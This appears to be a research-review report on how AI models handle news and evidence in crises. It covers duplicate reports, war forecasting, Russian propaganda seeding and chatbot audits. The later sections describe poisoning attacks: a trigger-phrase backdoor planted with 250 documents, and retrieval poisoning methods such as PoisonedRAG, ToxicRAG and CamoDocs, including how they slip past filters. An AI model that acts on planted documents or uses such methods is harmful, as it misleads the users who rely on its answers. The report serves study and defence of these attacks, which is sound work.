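Many cases lie between independence and copying. Two reporters at the same hospital may rely on one spokesman for the death toll but count the ambulances themselves. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, quote a standard formula for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors. If the errors of $k$ estimates have correlation $\rho$, the estimates are together worth

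$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five death tolls are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and ten are worth only about 1.8.

A denial is also evidence, but often weak. Suppose a ministry denies 90% of real strikes and 99% of false reports, and confirms the rest. Its denial would lower the 17% probability only to 16%, because the ministry denies nearly everything. A confirmation would raise it to 68%.

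### Whether models notice copies

News outlets often copy one another. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, compared 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found near-copies of 18.9% of them at other outlets. The true share is higher, because they sampled only about 28% of a larger collection and often missed the matching article. Most of this copying is legitimate, as when newspapers reprint agency stories or titles with the same owner share articles.

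The researchers then tested whether language models treat copies as confirmation. They wrote claims about invented people, so that the models had no knowledge to fall back on, and attributed the reports to invented outlets. The table shows how many of the false claims each model accepted:

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three reports in different words | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
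|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Llama and phi4 accepted far more claims after three copies of a report than after one report, and the note made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the copied claims when it had the note. But it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently, and 36% when a note explained that they were rewrites of one story. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim after a single report, so copies could hardly raise its acceptance rate.

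The models' mistake was accepting claims more often when they saw three copies of a report than when they saw it once. Their high acceptance rate isn't a mistake in itself, because they had no way to tell the false claims from true ones and accepted both about equally often. All four models are old.

Newer models can do this arithmetic very well when told how the reports are related. Shao and colleagues set problems in which two sources each issue three reports, every report has a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt explains how closely the errors in a single source's reports are linked. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities. Adding an instruction to count each source only once made their typical answer in these cases less accurate by roughly 20 percentage points, because they followed it and ignored good evidence.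 The same instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, less accurate when the errors were independent and more accurate when the reports were exact copies.

So counting each source once is too crude. A news agency with reporters in three cities deserves more weight than three websites reprinting one of its stories. The model has to tell these cases apart using credits, bylines and wording, and wording is becoming less reliable. The software that Metales and colleagues used to find copies caught 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of the 200 articles that they had phi4 rewrite, and none of the versions by Llama or Gemini. As more websites use AI to rewrite the news, one report can appear in many different wordings, which is the form that most persuaded Gemini 2.5 Pro.

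Removing copied articles before the model reads anything works better than warning the model about them. When the researchers inserted false claims into real articles and showed phi4 only one article from each group of copies, it accepted 9% of the false claims instead of 57 to 67%. This kind of filtering also lowered the models' acceptance of true claims by 2.4 to 10 percentage points.

Asking several chatbots the same question is a poor way to check a claim. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that three AI agents that share a model family or document collection may provide much less independent information than three separate answers appear to provide. It is probably more useful to ask one chatbot where the claim comes from, such as who saw a strike and which outlet reported it first.

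### Forecasts from the first week of the war with Iran

The most direct test of how models interpret partial reports of a war is *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, by Li, Li and Zhou (2026). They reconstructed what the public could have known at 11 moments between 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, and 6 March. For each moment, they collected news from 12 established outlets, including Reuters, Al Jazeera and Fox News. They gave this news to five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3.5-35B and Kimi K2.5) and asked what would happen next.

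The researchers could check the answers to 42 of the questions by mid-March. They scored each answer by how close its probability was to the outcome, so a forecast of 80% got 0.8 if the event happened and 0.2 if it didn't.

| Theme | Number of questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Economic shocks | 9 | 0.79 |
| Outbreak and military spillover | 13 | 0.74 |
| Escalation and the spread to other countries | 13 | 0.67 |
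| Political signals and leadership | 7 | 0.67 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models are more reliable on economics and logistics, where causes and effects are fairly regular, than on ambiguous political signals. This is plausible, but the economic questions also seem easier. One was whether oil prices could become volatile after attacks on an oil refinery and a tanker. Each theme also has so few questions that a single one can noticeably affect its score. On average, the models gave an 82% chance that Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments, which it had not done when the study appeared. Without that question, the escalation theme's score would be about 0.71.

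The overall average of 0.72 is hard to interpret. Many questions were about whether the war would grow, and it did. If four in five of the events happened, a forecaster who answered 80% every time would score 0.68 without reading any news. The scoring also rewards overconfidence. If a model estimates that an event is 70% likely, its expected score is 0.58 for answering 70% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but 0.70 for answering 100%. GPT-5.4 had the lowest score, 0.63, which may only mean that its answers were less extreme than the other models'.

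The individual answers are more informative about conflicting reports. On 27 February the news included both the largest American build-up in the region since 2003 and reports from Omani mediators of significant progress in talks. GPT-5.4 gave a 75% chance of direct US strikes. Asked separately whether the United States might put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action, it gave 60%. Even allowing for the word "might", these answers are hard to reconcile, and GPT-5.4 seems to have given more weight to whichever reports suited the question. Claude's answers, 90% and 36%, were more consistent. A few days later, Gemini gave a 65% chance that Britain would join the war directly, citing demands from opposition politicians such as Nigel Farage. Claude gave 18%, noting that the Royal Navy had no warships in the Gulf.

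The models' forecasts of how long the war would last also changed. Before the first strikes, all five predicted a fairly quick settlement. By 6 March they mostly predicted a fragile pause in four to eight weeks and a lasting settlement only after months or years. The later forecasts have held up well, as the United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on 8 April, just under five weeks later, with Pakistan as mediator. GPT-5.4 had predicted a "messy, indirect, negotiated ceasefire".

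More specific forecasts did worse. Claude forecast a formal framework in 6 to 12 weeks, but the two governments took nearly 15 weeks to sign a memorandum. Gemini forecast an end to hostilities in three to six months, but the ceasefire collapsed after three months, on 8 July, and the war was still going on at the end of November. The models predicted the first pause better than what came after it, though one war is too little to judge by.

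The study does not test planted falsehoods. The news packages contained no fake websites or anonymous social media posts, although established outlets sometimes carry false stories too, as The Telegraph did with the Chinese cargo plane. The models also didn't have to search for anything, since the researchers had already chosen the outlets.

### Why tests on past crises can flatter models

Li and colleagues chose a current war because a model's training data may include the outcome of an older one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes less obvious ways the outcome can leak into a test.

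Some questions can be answered from the rule used to select them. One set contained only questions whose outcomes were known by January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Nobody could confirm a "no" before 2036, so the answer had to be yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in that set had this flaw, as did at least 10% in another.

Questions that researchers write from old news reports have a related problem, because journalists seldom report that nothing happened. In one such set, even simple classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right. The fog-of-war study may have the same problem. Its 11 moments were chosen partly by asking five people in the Middle East which events they remembered most vividly, so the questions tend to be about events that turned out to matter.

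Search engines can also return information from after the date a researcher specifies, because publishers update pages without changing the date on them. Paleka and colleagues searched for pages from January to September 2024 about Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize that October. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize. Even when pages are old, their ranking can reflect later events. A search for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 returned results about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

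Something similar probably happened in the study by Li and colleagues. In an answer that should have used only news from before the first strikes on 28 February, Claude mentioned that Mojtaba Khamenei had succeeded his father as supreme leader and that Iran had hit American bases in five countries. The study's timeline dates the succession to 3 March. A news page updated after its original publication would explain the error. When asked whether Iran would retaliate, Claude answered 95% and the other four models answered between 80% and 90%, so the leak probably made little difference to this question. But all five models received the same text, so the leak may have affected the other models' answers too, and leaks may have mattered more for other questions.

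Official training cutoffs offer only partial protection against testing a model on events it already knows about. When Paleka and colleagues told GPT-4o that its knowledge ended in November 2023, a month after its stated cutoff, it gave the correct date for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November, though it may have guessed. A model that can search may also find human forecasters' estimates and repeat them, in which case matching their accuracy is very weak evidence that it can forecast. The safest method is to record a model's forecasts before the events and wait for the outcomes, which is slow.

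### Too much weight on rumours, too little on news

More news doesn't always improve a forecast. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models, including GPT-5, 150 yes-or-no questions about events in the first seven months of 2025. The models answered each question once without news and once with up to ten news extracts from before the question's creation date. With news, average accuracy across all models and topics fell from 64% to 62%. It rose from 47% to 59% in finance and fell from 85% to 80% in geopolitics. The fall in geopolitics is only five answers out of 100 and may be chance, but the news evidently didn't help much there.

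Karkar and Chopra describe three ways in which the extracts misled models:

- Recency bias: the model gives the latest headlines too much weight compared with longer-term patterns.
- Definition drift: the news changes what the model takes a term to mean. Asked when applications would open for MATS, an academic programme, one model decided that the question was about the Mid-America Trucking Show.
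- Rumour overweighting: the model treats speculation as if it were established fact.

The third is probably the most dangerous in a war. One of the questions was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model correctly answered no with 85% confidence, citing precedent and the obstacles to such a policy. After reading headlines from late April and May suggesting that a rise to 150% was likely, it wrongly switched to yes with 65% confidence.

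Headlines saying a tariff increase is imminent are weak evidence because they often appear when no increase follows. Suppose they appear in 90% of cases where an increase follows and 60% of cases where it doesn't. Seeing one should then multiply the odds of an increase by 1.5, which would raise a 15% chance to about 21%. The same goes for reports that an invasion or a ceasefire is imminent.

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) seems to find the opposite, that models revise their forecasts too little. Its test, EvolveCast, uses 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item from around the time people were discussing it on Metaculus, a forecasting website. After the news, the models' probabilities usually moved much less than the average human forecast did.

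The tests covered only small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, which gave their probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10. That scale is too coarse to show a change from 62% to 64%, so it may account for part of the shortfall, but a second measure, based on the models' internal probabilities, gave similar results. The human forecasters may also have been reacting to other news.

The two findings are compatible. Karkar and Chopra judged forecasts by what eventually happened, and in their examples news changed the answer. Yuan and colleagues instead looked at the size of every revision. The amount of news also matters. When Yuan and colleagues asked directly whether one news item should move a forecast up, down or not at all, the larger models tended to answer "not at all". Given the whole series of updates, the same models more often predicted a rise where the human forecast had stayed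 the same.

A model can also make both errors if it reacts about equally to strong and weak evidence. Suppose a forecast of 30% should rise to 90% when a government confirms an attack, but only to 33% after an anonymous rumour. A model that goes to 50% in both cases is 40 points too low in the first and 17 points too high in the second. Telling it to react more strongly to news would reduce the first error but worsen the second. The model would do better to estimate how often each kind of report turns out to be false.

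### When a crisis enters a new phase

During a long crisis, a model can also misread people's reactions because the situation behind their words has changed. Alim, Tamim and colleagues studied this in *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), using about 200,000 Facebook and YouTube comments on the uprising in Bangladesh in July and August 2024. Within eight weeks the country went through protests, an internet blackout, the fall of its government and a flood. Native speakers labelled each comment positive, negative or neutral.

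The researchers trained four small language models on comments up to 5 August, the day the government fell, and tested them on comments from the rest of the month. The best model, BanglaBERT, classified 55% of the comments from the last 11 days correctly, compared with 75% when it was trained and tested on comments from all phases. Since 56% of the comments in those 11 days were negative, a program that always answered "negative" would have done slightly better. The models trained on the early period had fewer examples, which may explain some of the drop, but it is still large given that the language and platforms stayed the same.

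Alim and colleagues did not run this test on large language models, so it can't show how much accuracy ChatGPT would lose between phases. GPT-4o-mini was the best large model without special training, scoring 76% on comments from all phases. It had trouble with sarcasm and with political comments whose meaning depended on the stage of the uprising. For example, "Ah, what a matter of pride!" looks like praise without the headline above it, in which the prime minister says that a man who used to work in her house now owns four billion taka. Adding the original post to each comment raised the small models' accuracy by 7 to 11 points. A chatbot that judges public opinion from isolated comments lacks that context.

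Public sentiment changed in jumps, and the largest came when the internet returned and the government fell. A system trained on data from the first weeks of a crisis can therefore fail suddenly, and a test on comments drawn at random from the whole period won't reveal the failure. Labelling a few hundred new comments by hand after each major event would show whether the system still works.

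## Seeding the open web with false stories for AI to find

News outlets mostly copy one another for ordinary commercial reasons, and language models can mistake the copies for independent confirmation. The operators of the Pravda network copy on a far larger scale and for political ends. Their websites republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages but have few readers. Many researchers think the material is meant for AI systems to find, which would make the network a case of LLM grooming. Two audits in spring 2025 tested how often chatbots repeat the network's stories, and their headline results were 33% and 5%.

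### What the Pravda network publishes

VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, discovered the network in 2023. Its *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes 193 sites that shared servers, layouts or icons. Of these, 147 carried Russian and Ukrainian local news, and the oldest dated from 2013. Another 41, mostly named after Ukrainian towns, appeared in 2022 after the Russian invasion. The last five, which had "pravda" (Russian for "truth") in their addresses, started publishing in June 2023 for readers in Western countries.

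The sites produce no original articles. Software copies posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, reports from Russian news agencies and statements from official websites, then translates them. In one French article, it translated the name of the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, as "The Column". The five Western sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months.

DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) reports that by early 2025 the Pravda network was using 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries and regions. A newer count in *Link by link* (2025), by the London think tank the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, puts the total at 87 sites and 5.8 million articles since 2014. The lower number of sites doesn't mean the network is shrinking, because its operators have been moving separate sites to subdomains of one address, and researchers don't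 all count the same things.

Its daily output is less certain. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, extrapolated the often-quoted figure of 3.6 million articles in 2024 from an average of 20,273 articles every 48 hours in a sample of the sites. The website PULSE-Z gives about 6,000 a day for 2024, or 2.2 million for the year, and up to 23,000 a day in May 2025. Output has since dropped on at least the German site. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* reports that the German broadcaster NDR found more than 800,000 articles there over three years, or about 730 a day, but only about 100 a day in June 2026.

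The network can still make one unsupported story look like many separate reports. In early February 2026, more than twenty of its sites claimed without evidence that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had a call with the Belgian prime minister, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026).

### Whether AI is the intended audience

The copying, the automation and the Russian sources are well documented, but the aim of reaching AI systems is inferred mainly from how few people read the sites. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that one English-language site had 955 unique visitors a month and that the network's accounts on X averaged 23 followers. The visitor figure may be too low for the network's English pages as a whole, because VIGINUM recorded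 36,700 visits to the English site in November 2023 and some of that traffic may have moved to the new addresses.

NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling a meeting there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Dougan isn't known to run the Pravda network, although it has spread some of his stories. VIGINUM traced the network's administration to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

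Other motives could explain a website with many articles and few readers. The operators started about nine years before ChatGPT existed, and much of their work is ordinary search engine optimisation, which aims to get pages to the top of search results. They may also be publishing many articles to show a large output to whoever pays them. Researchers have become more confident about the motive without much new evidence. The American Sunlight Project wrote of "potential LLM grooming" in February 2025, while in its 2026 threat report the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, treats the grooming as established.

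A page designed to rank well on Google can also reach a chatbot, so the motive behind the page makes little difference to a person asking the chatbot about a war.

### Training data and live search

A planted story can enter a model's answer through its training data or through a live search. The training route usually takes months and can take a year, because a program has to copy the page and the developer has to include it in a training collection, then train, test and release the model. A false report from the first day of the twelve-day war could not have reached anyone this way until long after the ceasefire.

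False stories can reach a chatbot much faster through search, because it can retrieve a page as soon as a search engine has indexed it. VIGINUM found that the French Pravda site did not appear among the top results for broad searches such as "France Ukraine", but could come first on Google for narrow ones about current events. In the first hours of an attack, people ask about a particular town, bridge or general, and few reliable pages compete for those searches.

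False stories in training data can still affect how a model judges later news. Suppose years of stories about secret American weapons laboratories in Ukraine have raised the probability a model gives to such a laboratory from 1% to 5%. A news report then appears that is four times as likely if the laboratory exists as if it doesn't. The report would raise the model's estimate to about 17%, compared with about 4% if it had never been trained on the stories. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has shown that the Pravda network has had such an effect.

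The network's share of all training text is probably tiny. If its 5.8 million articles average 500 tokens (the pieces of words that models process), they contain about 3 billion tokens, or 0.02% of a training set of 15 trillion. Developers also remove many duplicates, and some block the sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model trained without text from the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions. But the network could account for a large share of the text on a subject that hardly anyone else writes about.

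Blocking the network's addresses doesn't stop its stories from arriving through other websites. ISD found 919 sites outside the network that linked to its articles between July 2024 and July 2025. It examined one page from each of the 303 that published in English, and 81% of those pages treated the article as credible. They included pages from The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes. Search engines treat links as a sign that a page is relevant, so even a critical link can raise its ranking.

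Links to the Pravda network have also appeared on Wikipedia and in X's Community Notes, which Grok sometimes uses to correct its answers. A note that cites a Pravda article could make those answers less accurate instead.

### Why two audits got 33% and 5%

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false narratives that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers, rebutted them in 48% and gave no useful response in 18%. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, reported a similar test run a few weeks later and found little support for the grooming theory.

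| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2025 | October 2025 (tested on 22 April) |
| Chatbots | Ten | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok |
| Questions | 15 narratives, each with a neutral, a leading and a malign prompt | 13 prompts: five from NewsGuard, three on widely debunked claims, five on obscure claims |
| Answers | 450 | 416, from repeating each prompt in two countries |
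| What counts as a failure | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat urging caution | Confirming the claim |
| Failures | 33% | 5% |
| Answers linking to the network | 12% | 8% |

The audits found similar rates of chatbots citing the network. They differ mainly in how often chatbots repeated its claims, and the prompts could explain much of that difference. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were malign. If chatbots repeated the claims in response to 80% of those, they would need to do so for only about 10% of the neutral and leading prompts to give an average of 33%.

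The two audits also classified answers differently. If a chatbot wrote that a claim was circulating but unconfirmed, NewsGuard could count that as repeating misinformation, while Alyukov and colleagues would not count it as support. They accuse NewsGuard of mixing repeated claims with claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. That criticism is only partly fair, because NewsGuard puts answers that identify a claim as misinformation in a separate category. Their complaint that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts is stronger. NewsGuard also withheld the results for individual chatbots, so outsiders cannot check whether the four that both audits tested did better than the rest.

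The later date probably helped the chatbots. Newspapers had widely covered NewsGuard's findings by 22 April, so a chatbot that searched for one of the five borrowed claims could find articles explaining that the claim was false. Developers could also have fixed those answers.

Both samples are effectively smaller than their answer counts suggest. Alyukov and colleagues asked each of their 13 questions 32 times, and three of the four chatbots nearly always gave the same kind of answer when a question was repeated, so the 21 answers that supported a false claim may come from only a few questions. NewsGuard's 450 answers likewise cover only 15 stories.

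NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the subject. On 10 March 2025, within days of publishing the audit, it launched a paid service that supplies AI companies with lists of false narratives and the sites spreading them, and it cited the audit in the announcement. This is a reason to want the full prompts and results, though it doesn't show that the 33% figure is wrong.

Neither audit shows that the Pravda network caused the false answers. In NewsGuard's audit, about 151 of 450 chatbot answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 of the 450 linked to the network's stories, so at least 95 of the false answers had no such link. Some of those 95 may have drawn on the network's pages without citing them, but they could also have drawn on the original stories, since the network copies its content from elsewhere.

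### Whether data voids are a rival explanation

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids. Of the 34 answers that cited the network, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from the researchers' own prompts about obscure claims, such as stories about biological laboratories in Armenia. No answers to the prompts about widely debunked claims cited it. Only four of the 34 answers used the links to support a false claim, though about a third of the others presented the network's version as one side of "conflicting reports". Almost all the citations came from Copilot. PULSE-Z reports that in a Washington Post test, Copilot also accepted a story from the network about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Donald Trump, while ChatGPT did better.

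This is good evidence that chatbots seldom rely on the network when better sources are available, but weaker evidence against deliberate seeding. Alyukov and colleagues argue that an operation aimed at data voids would concentrate on niche subjects, whereas the Pravda network translates almost everything its sources publish. But publishing almost everything also covers niche subjects, and automation makes that easy. If the operators are already copying every Telegram post about every village, they don't need to predict which village will matter next month.

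The distinction between seeding and data voids, where little reliable reporting exists, matters more for the remedy. Search companies could block the sites if seeding were the whole problem. But if voids are the problem, other unreliable sources could replace the blocked sites, and more reporting from neglected places would help more. The citations also provide almost no evidence about training data, since a model that had learned a story in training could repeat it without a link.

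### Audits from 2026

The largest recent audit, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), found very few links to the Pravda network. The study, done for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, examined 18,263 answers that four AI assistants gave about Latvia's 2026 election. In Russian, 34.6% of the answers cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of the citations to such sources. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* counts 44 of 4,531, including answers about a Swedish election, and names the Russian foreign ministry and the state outlet Sputnik among the more common sources.

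The assistants cited hostile-state sources most often on well-documented topics, which the data-void explanation doesn't predict. The explanation might still hold if data voids depend on language, since a subject can have plenty of independent coverage in Latvian and little in Russian. The results from Sweden fit this, with 20.9% of answers in Russian citing such sources, compared with at most 0.6% in Swedish, English, Arabic or Somali. The share of answers citing these sources did not rise before the Latvian election, so the researchers mostly blame the way assistants choose sources, not a coordinated campaign.

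The answers were generally factual, so these percentages don't measure false claims. But only 42 of the 773 answers that drew on selected Russian state media named the outlet in the text. An earlier ISD test in five western European languages found that almost a fifth of chatbots' answers about the war in Ukraine cited sources attributed to the Russian state. Judging by citations, AI answers draw on Russia's openly state-run media far more often than on its covert network.

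Tests of false claims give more worrying results. In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published an audit of 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports that 16.6% of the answers could serve as propaganda and 52% rejected or debunked the claims. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the other 31% used the organisation's narratives without mentioning their source. Mistral's model, for instance, confirmed a false story about Ukrainian officials mining cryptocurrency at state power stations. In response, Mistral said it takes disinformation extremely seriously, and OpenAI said ChatGPT draws on a wide range of sources and cites them openly.

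The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) got the highest figure by asking only about data voids, in this case subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites covered and mainstream media did not. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Because GDI selected the subjects this way, these are not general error rates. They also include answers that repeated a claim with a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral did so in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all answers.

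One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says it had not. Claude attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation, which is close to the best answer a chatbot could give without other reports. Mistral was asked eight times and simply said yes in one answer. It also said that it had no evidence, that the ministry had made the claim, and that such claims are sometimes exaggerated.

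GDI's questions are probably a better guide to the first hours of a battle than a test of well-known falsehoods, because an army's statement about a village is often the only report available then. Chatbots did much better on the narratives NPR and NewsGuard tested, some of which were months old.

GDI also tried having Claude exclude a list of 191 sites. The number of answers whose search results included those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one, but Claude agreed with the claims about as often as before (10 and 13 times out of 34). The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the same claims being available on other sites.

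### Planting documents in training data

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could cheaply insert chosen content into training data. Some image collections were distributed as lists of web addresses, and each developer downloaded the images separately. Some of the addresses had expired, so an attacker could buy them and put new content there. For about $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large collections.

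Carlini and colleagues' other attack used Wikipedia's regular snapshots, which many developers train on. Because the timing was predictable, an attacker could insert a falsehood just before the snapshot copied an article. A volunteer might remove it minutes later, but the snapshot would keep it. This would suit someone spreading lies about a crisis, when editors are busy and articles change every few minutes. The researchers showed that an attacker could place the content, but left open how much of it a language model would repeat as fact.

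In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many planted documents it takes to corrupt a language model during training. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included documents made of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random tokens. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared, but with 100 the attack did not work reliably.

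In the study, 250 documents were enough to poison both the smallest model and the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much text. Those documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. At 6,000 articles a day, the Pravda network would publish 250 documents in an hour.

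But the experiment only implanted a trigger for gibberish, and changing a model's belief about the world is probably much harder. The trigger phrase appeared nowhere else in the training data, so no other documents counteracted the 250 planted ones. A huge number of accurate articles would contradict a false claim about Zelensky, and the more such articles there are, the more planted documents might well be needed.

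A little-known town is closer to the experiment's conditions. If most of a model's training text about the town comes from one propaganda network, the town's name could work somewhat like the trigger phrase, and people would start typing it when fighting reached the town. The study did not test this, and 250 documents might not be enough. Still, the Pravda network had sites for 41 towns by the end of 2022, many of them near the front line.

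## Planted documents in search results and the defences against them

In retrieval poisoning, an attacker starts from one question, writes a document to suit it and plants the document where a search will find it. This is more targeted than the Pravda network's approach, which is to publish almost everything in case someone asks about it.

Planting documents already works on commercial chatbots. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, in March 2026, a television consumer programme invented a fitness tracker, the Apollo-9, and seeded the web with fake reviews, rankings and testimonials. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations. The fake pages had no competition because nobody else had written about the Apollo-9. Fake pages about a village that came under fire twenty minutes ago would also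 have almost no competition.

### How a planted document changes an answer

A typical retrieval system turns the question and every document in its collection into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that come out similar for texts on similar subjects. It then scores each document $T_i$ against the question $Q$:

$$S(Q,T_i)=\text{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\,f_T(T_i)\big)$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the programs that compute the embeddings, and Sim measures how close two embeddings are. Only the $k$ highest-scoring documents go into the model's input. The score measures how similar a document is to the question, regardless of whether the document is true.

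Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, the study that introduced this attack, derive two conditions for a planted document:

- Retrieval condition: the document scores high enough to be among the top $k$.
- Generation condition: with the document in its input, the model gives the attacker's answer.

For the attack to succeed, a search has to return the planted document, and the document then has to change the answer. If the search returns it 90% of the time and it changes the answer 70% of those times, the attack succeeds 63% of the time.

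Suppose a missile has just hit a bridge, and the only documents about it are two genuine reports and five planted ones. If $k$ is 5 and these seven documents outrank everything else, at least three of the five retrieved documents will be planted, however the system orders the seven.

The risk falls quickly as more genuine reports appear. If all documents about the bridge are equally likely to reach the top five, the chance that most of those five are planted falls to 50% with five genuine reports, 17% with ten and 4% with twenty. With 500 genuine reports, there is a 95% chance that none of the top five is planted.

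These figures are optimistic because attackers, unlike reporters, write their documents to rank well in search. But an attacker also has to guess what users will ask, which is hard for most subjects but easy when a bridge has just been hit.

### From five planted texts to one

Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each target question in a collection of 2,681,468 genuine texts. The system gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time, even though the simulated attacker could neither read the collection nor query the model. A large collection therefore offers little protection against texts written for a specific question. The researchers note that an attacker could add texts to a collection by editing Wikipedia, publishing a website or, for a company's private documents, using an insider. An insider could also plant texts on a classified network.

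Later attacks need fewer texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question and still beat earlier methods. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also used one document per question and produced the false answer in 61 to 91% of cases, depending on the model and question set.

ToxicRAG's documents present the false answer as a recent change to something that used to be true. This is worrying in a crisis because real news has the same form. A model also had to discard older information to accept the correct report on 3 January 2026 that Nicolás Maduro had been president until that morning.

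The test made the planted documents easy to retrieve, though. For one set of questions, the collection held 100 planted documents and only 115 to 127 genuine ones. The models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers tested no defences. The results are weak evidence about an attack on the whole web, but they may be a fair guide to what could happen during a new event with few reports.

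*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether planted documents can get past filters. Earlier attacks put the question's wording into the document, so a simple filter that deletes documents that closely repeat the question kept their success rate below 12%. CamoDocs avoids the repetition and succeeded in 26 to 78% of cases against the same filter.

CamoDocs succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 55% against Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged over seven defences. Those figures come from HotpotQA, the question set on which the attack worked best. On the other two sets, which the researchers tried only with models whose weights anyone can download, the averages were 25 to 35%. The attack used ten documents per question. A human editor would probably notice the out-of-place words in the samples, but software that retrieves documents automatically has no editor to check them.

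### One false article at the top of the results

A chatbot that can search repeatedly and choose what to read should be harder to fool than one that receives a fixed set of documents. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested this on an invented internet of 15,476 articles on 77 websites. Everything in it was fictional, including the laws and organisations, so that models could not answer from memory. The study also removed any question that GPT-5 got right without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587 questions.

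Six models answered each question ten times with ordinary search results and ten times with one false article at the top of the first search. The true articles stayed available. Models could search and read for up to 100 rounds, and had instructions to be sceptical and compare sources.

| Model | Correct with ordinary results | Correct with one false article first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
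| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last two rows don't measure deception, because those models could answer almost no questions to begin with. GPT-5 lost the most points and kept a smaller share of its original accuracy than o3 did (28%, against 35%).

One question was about the maximum fine under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles gave the correct figure, $2.5 million. The false article claimed that this figure came from an abandoned draft and that the real maximum was $8.7 million, citing a nonexistent study. GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure.

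The models barely reacted to the contradiction. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 searches and page reads per question with ordinary results and 6.61 with the false article. The models' stated confidence stayed high while their accuracy collapsed, so it would not have warned a user. More searching did not guarantee a correct answer either, as GPT-5 used its tools 162 times on one question about the order of events and still got it wrong.

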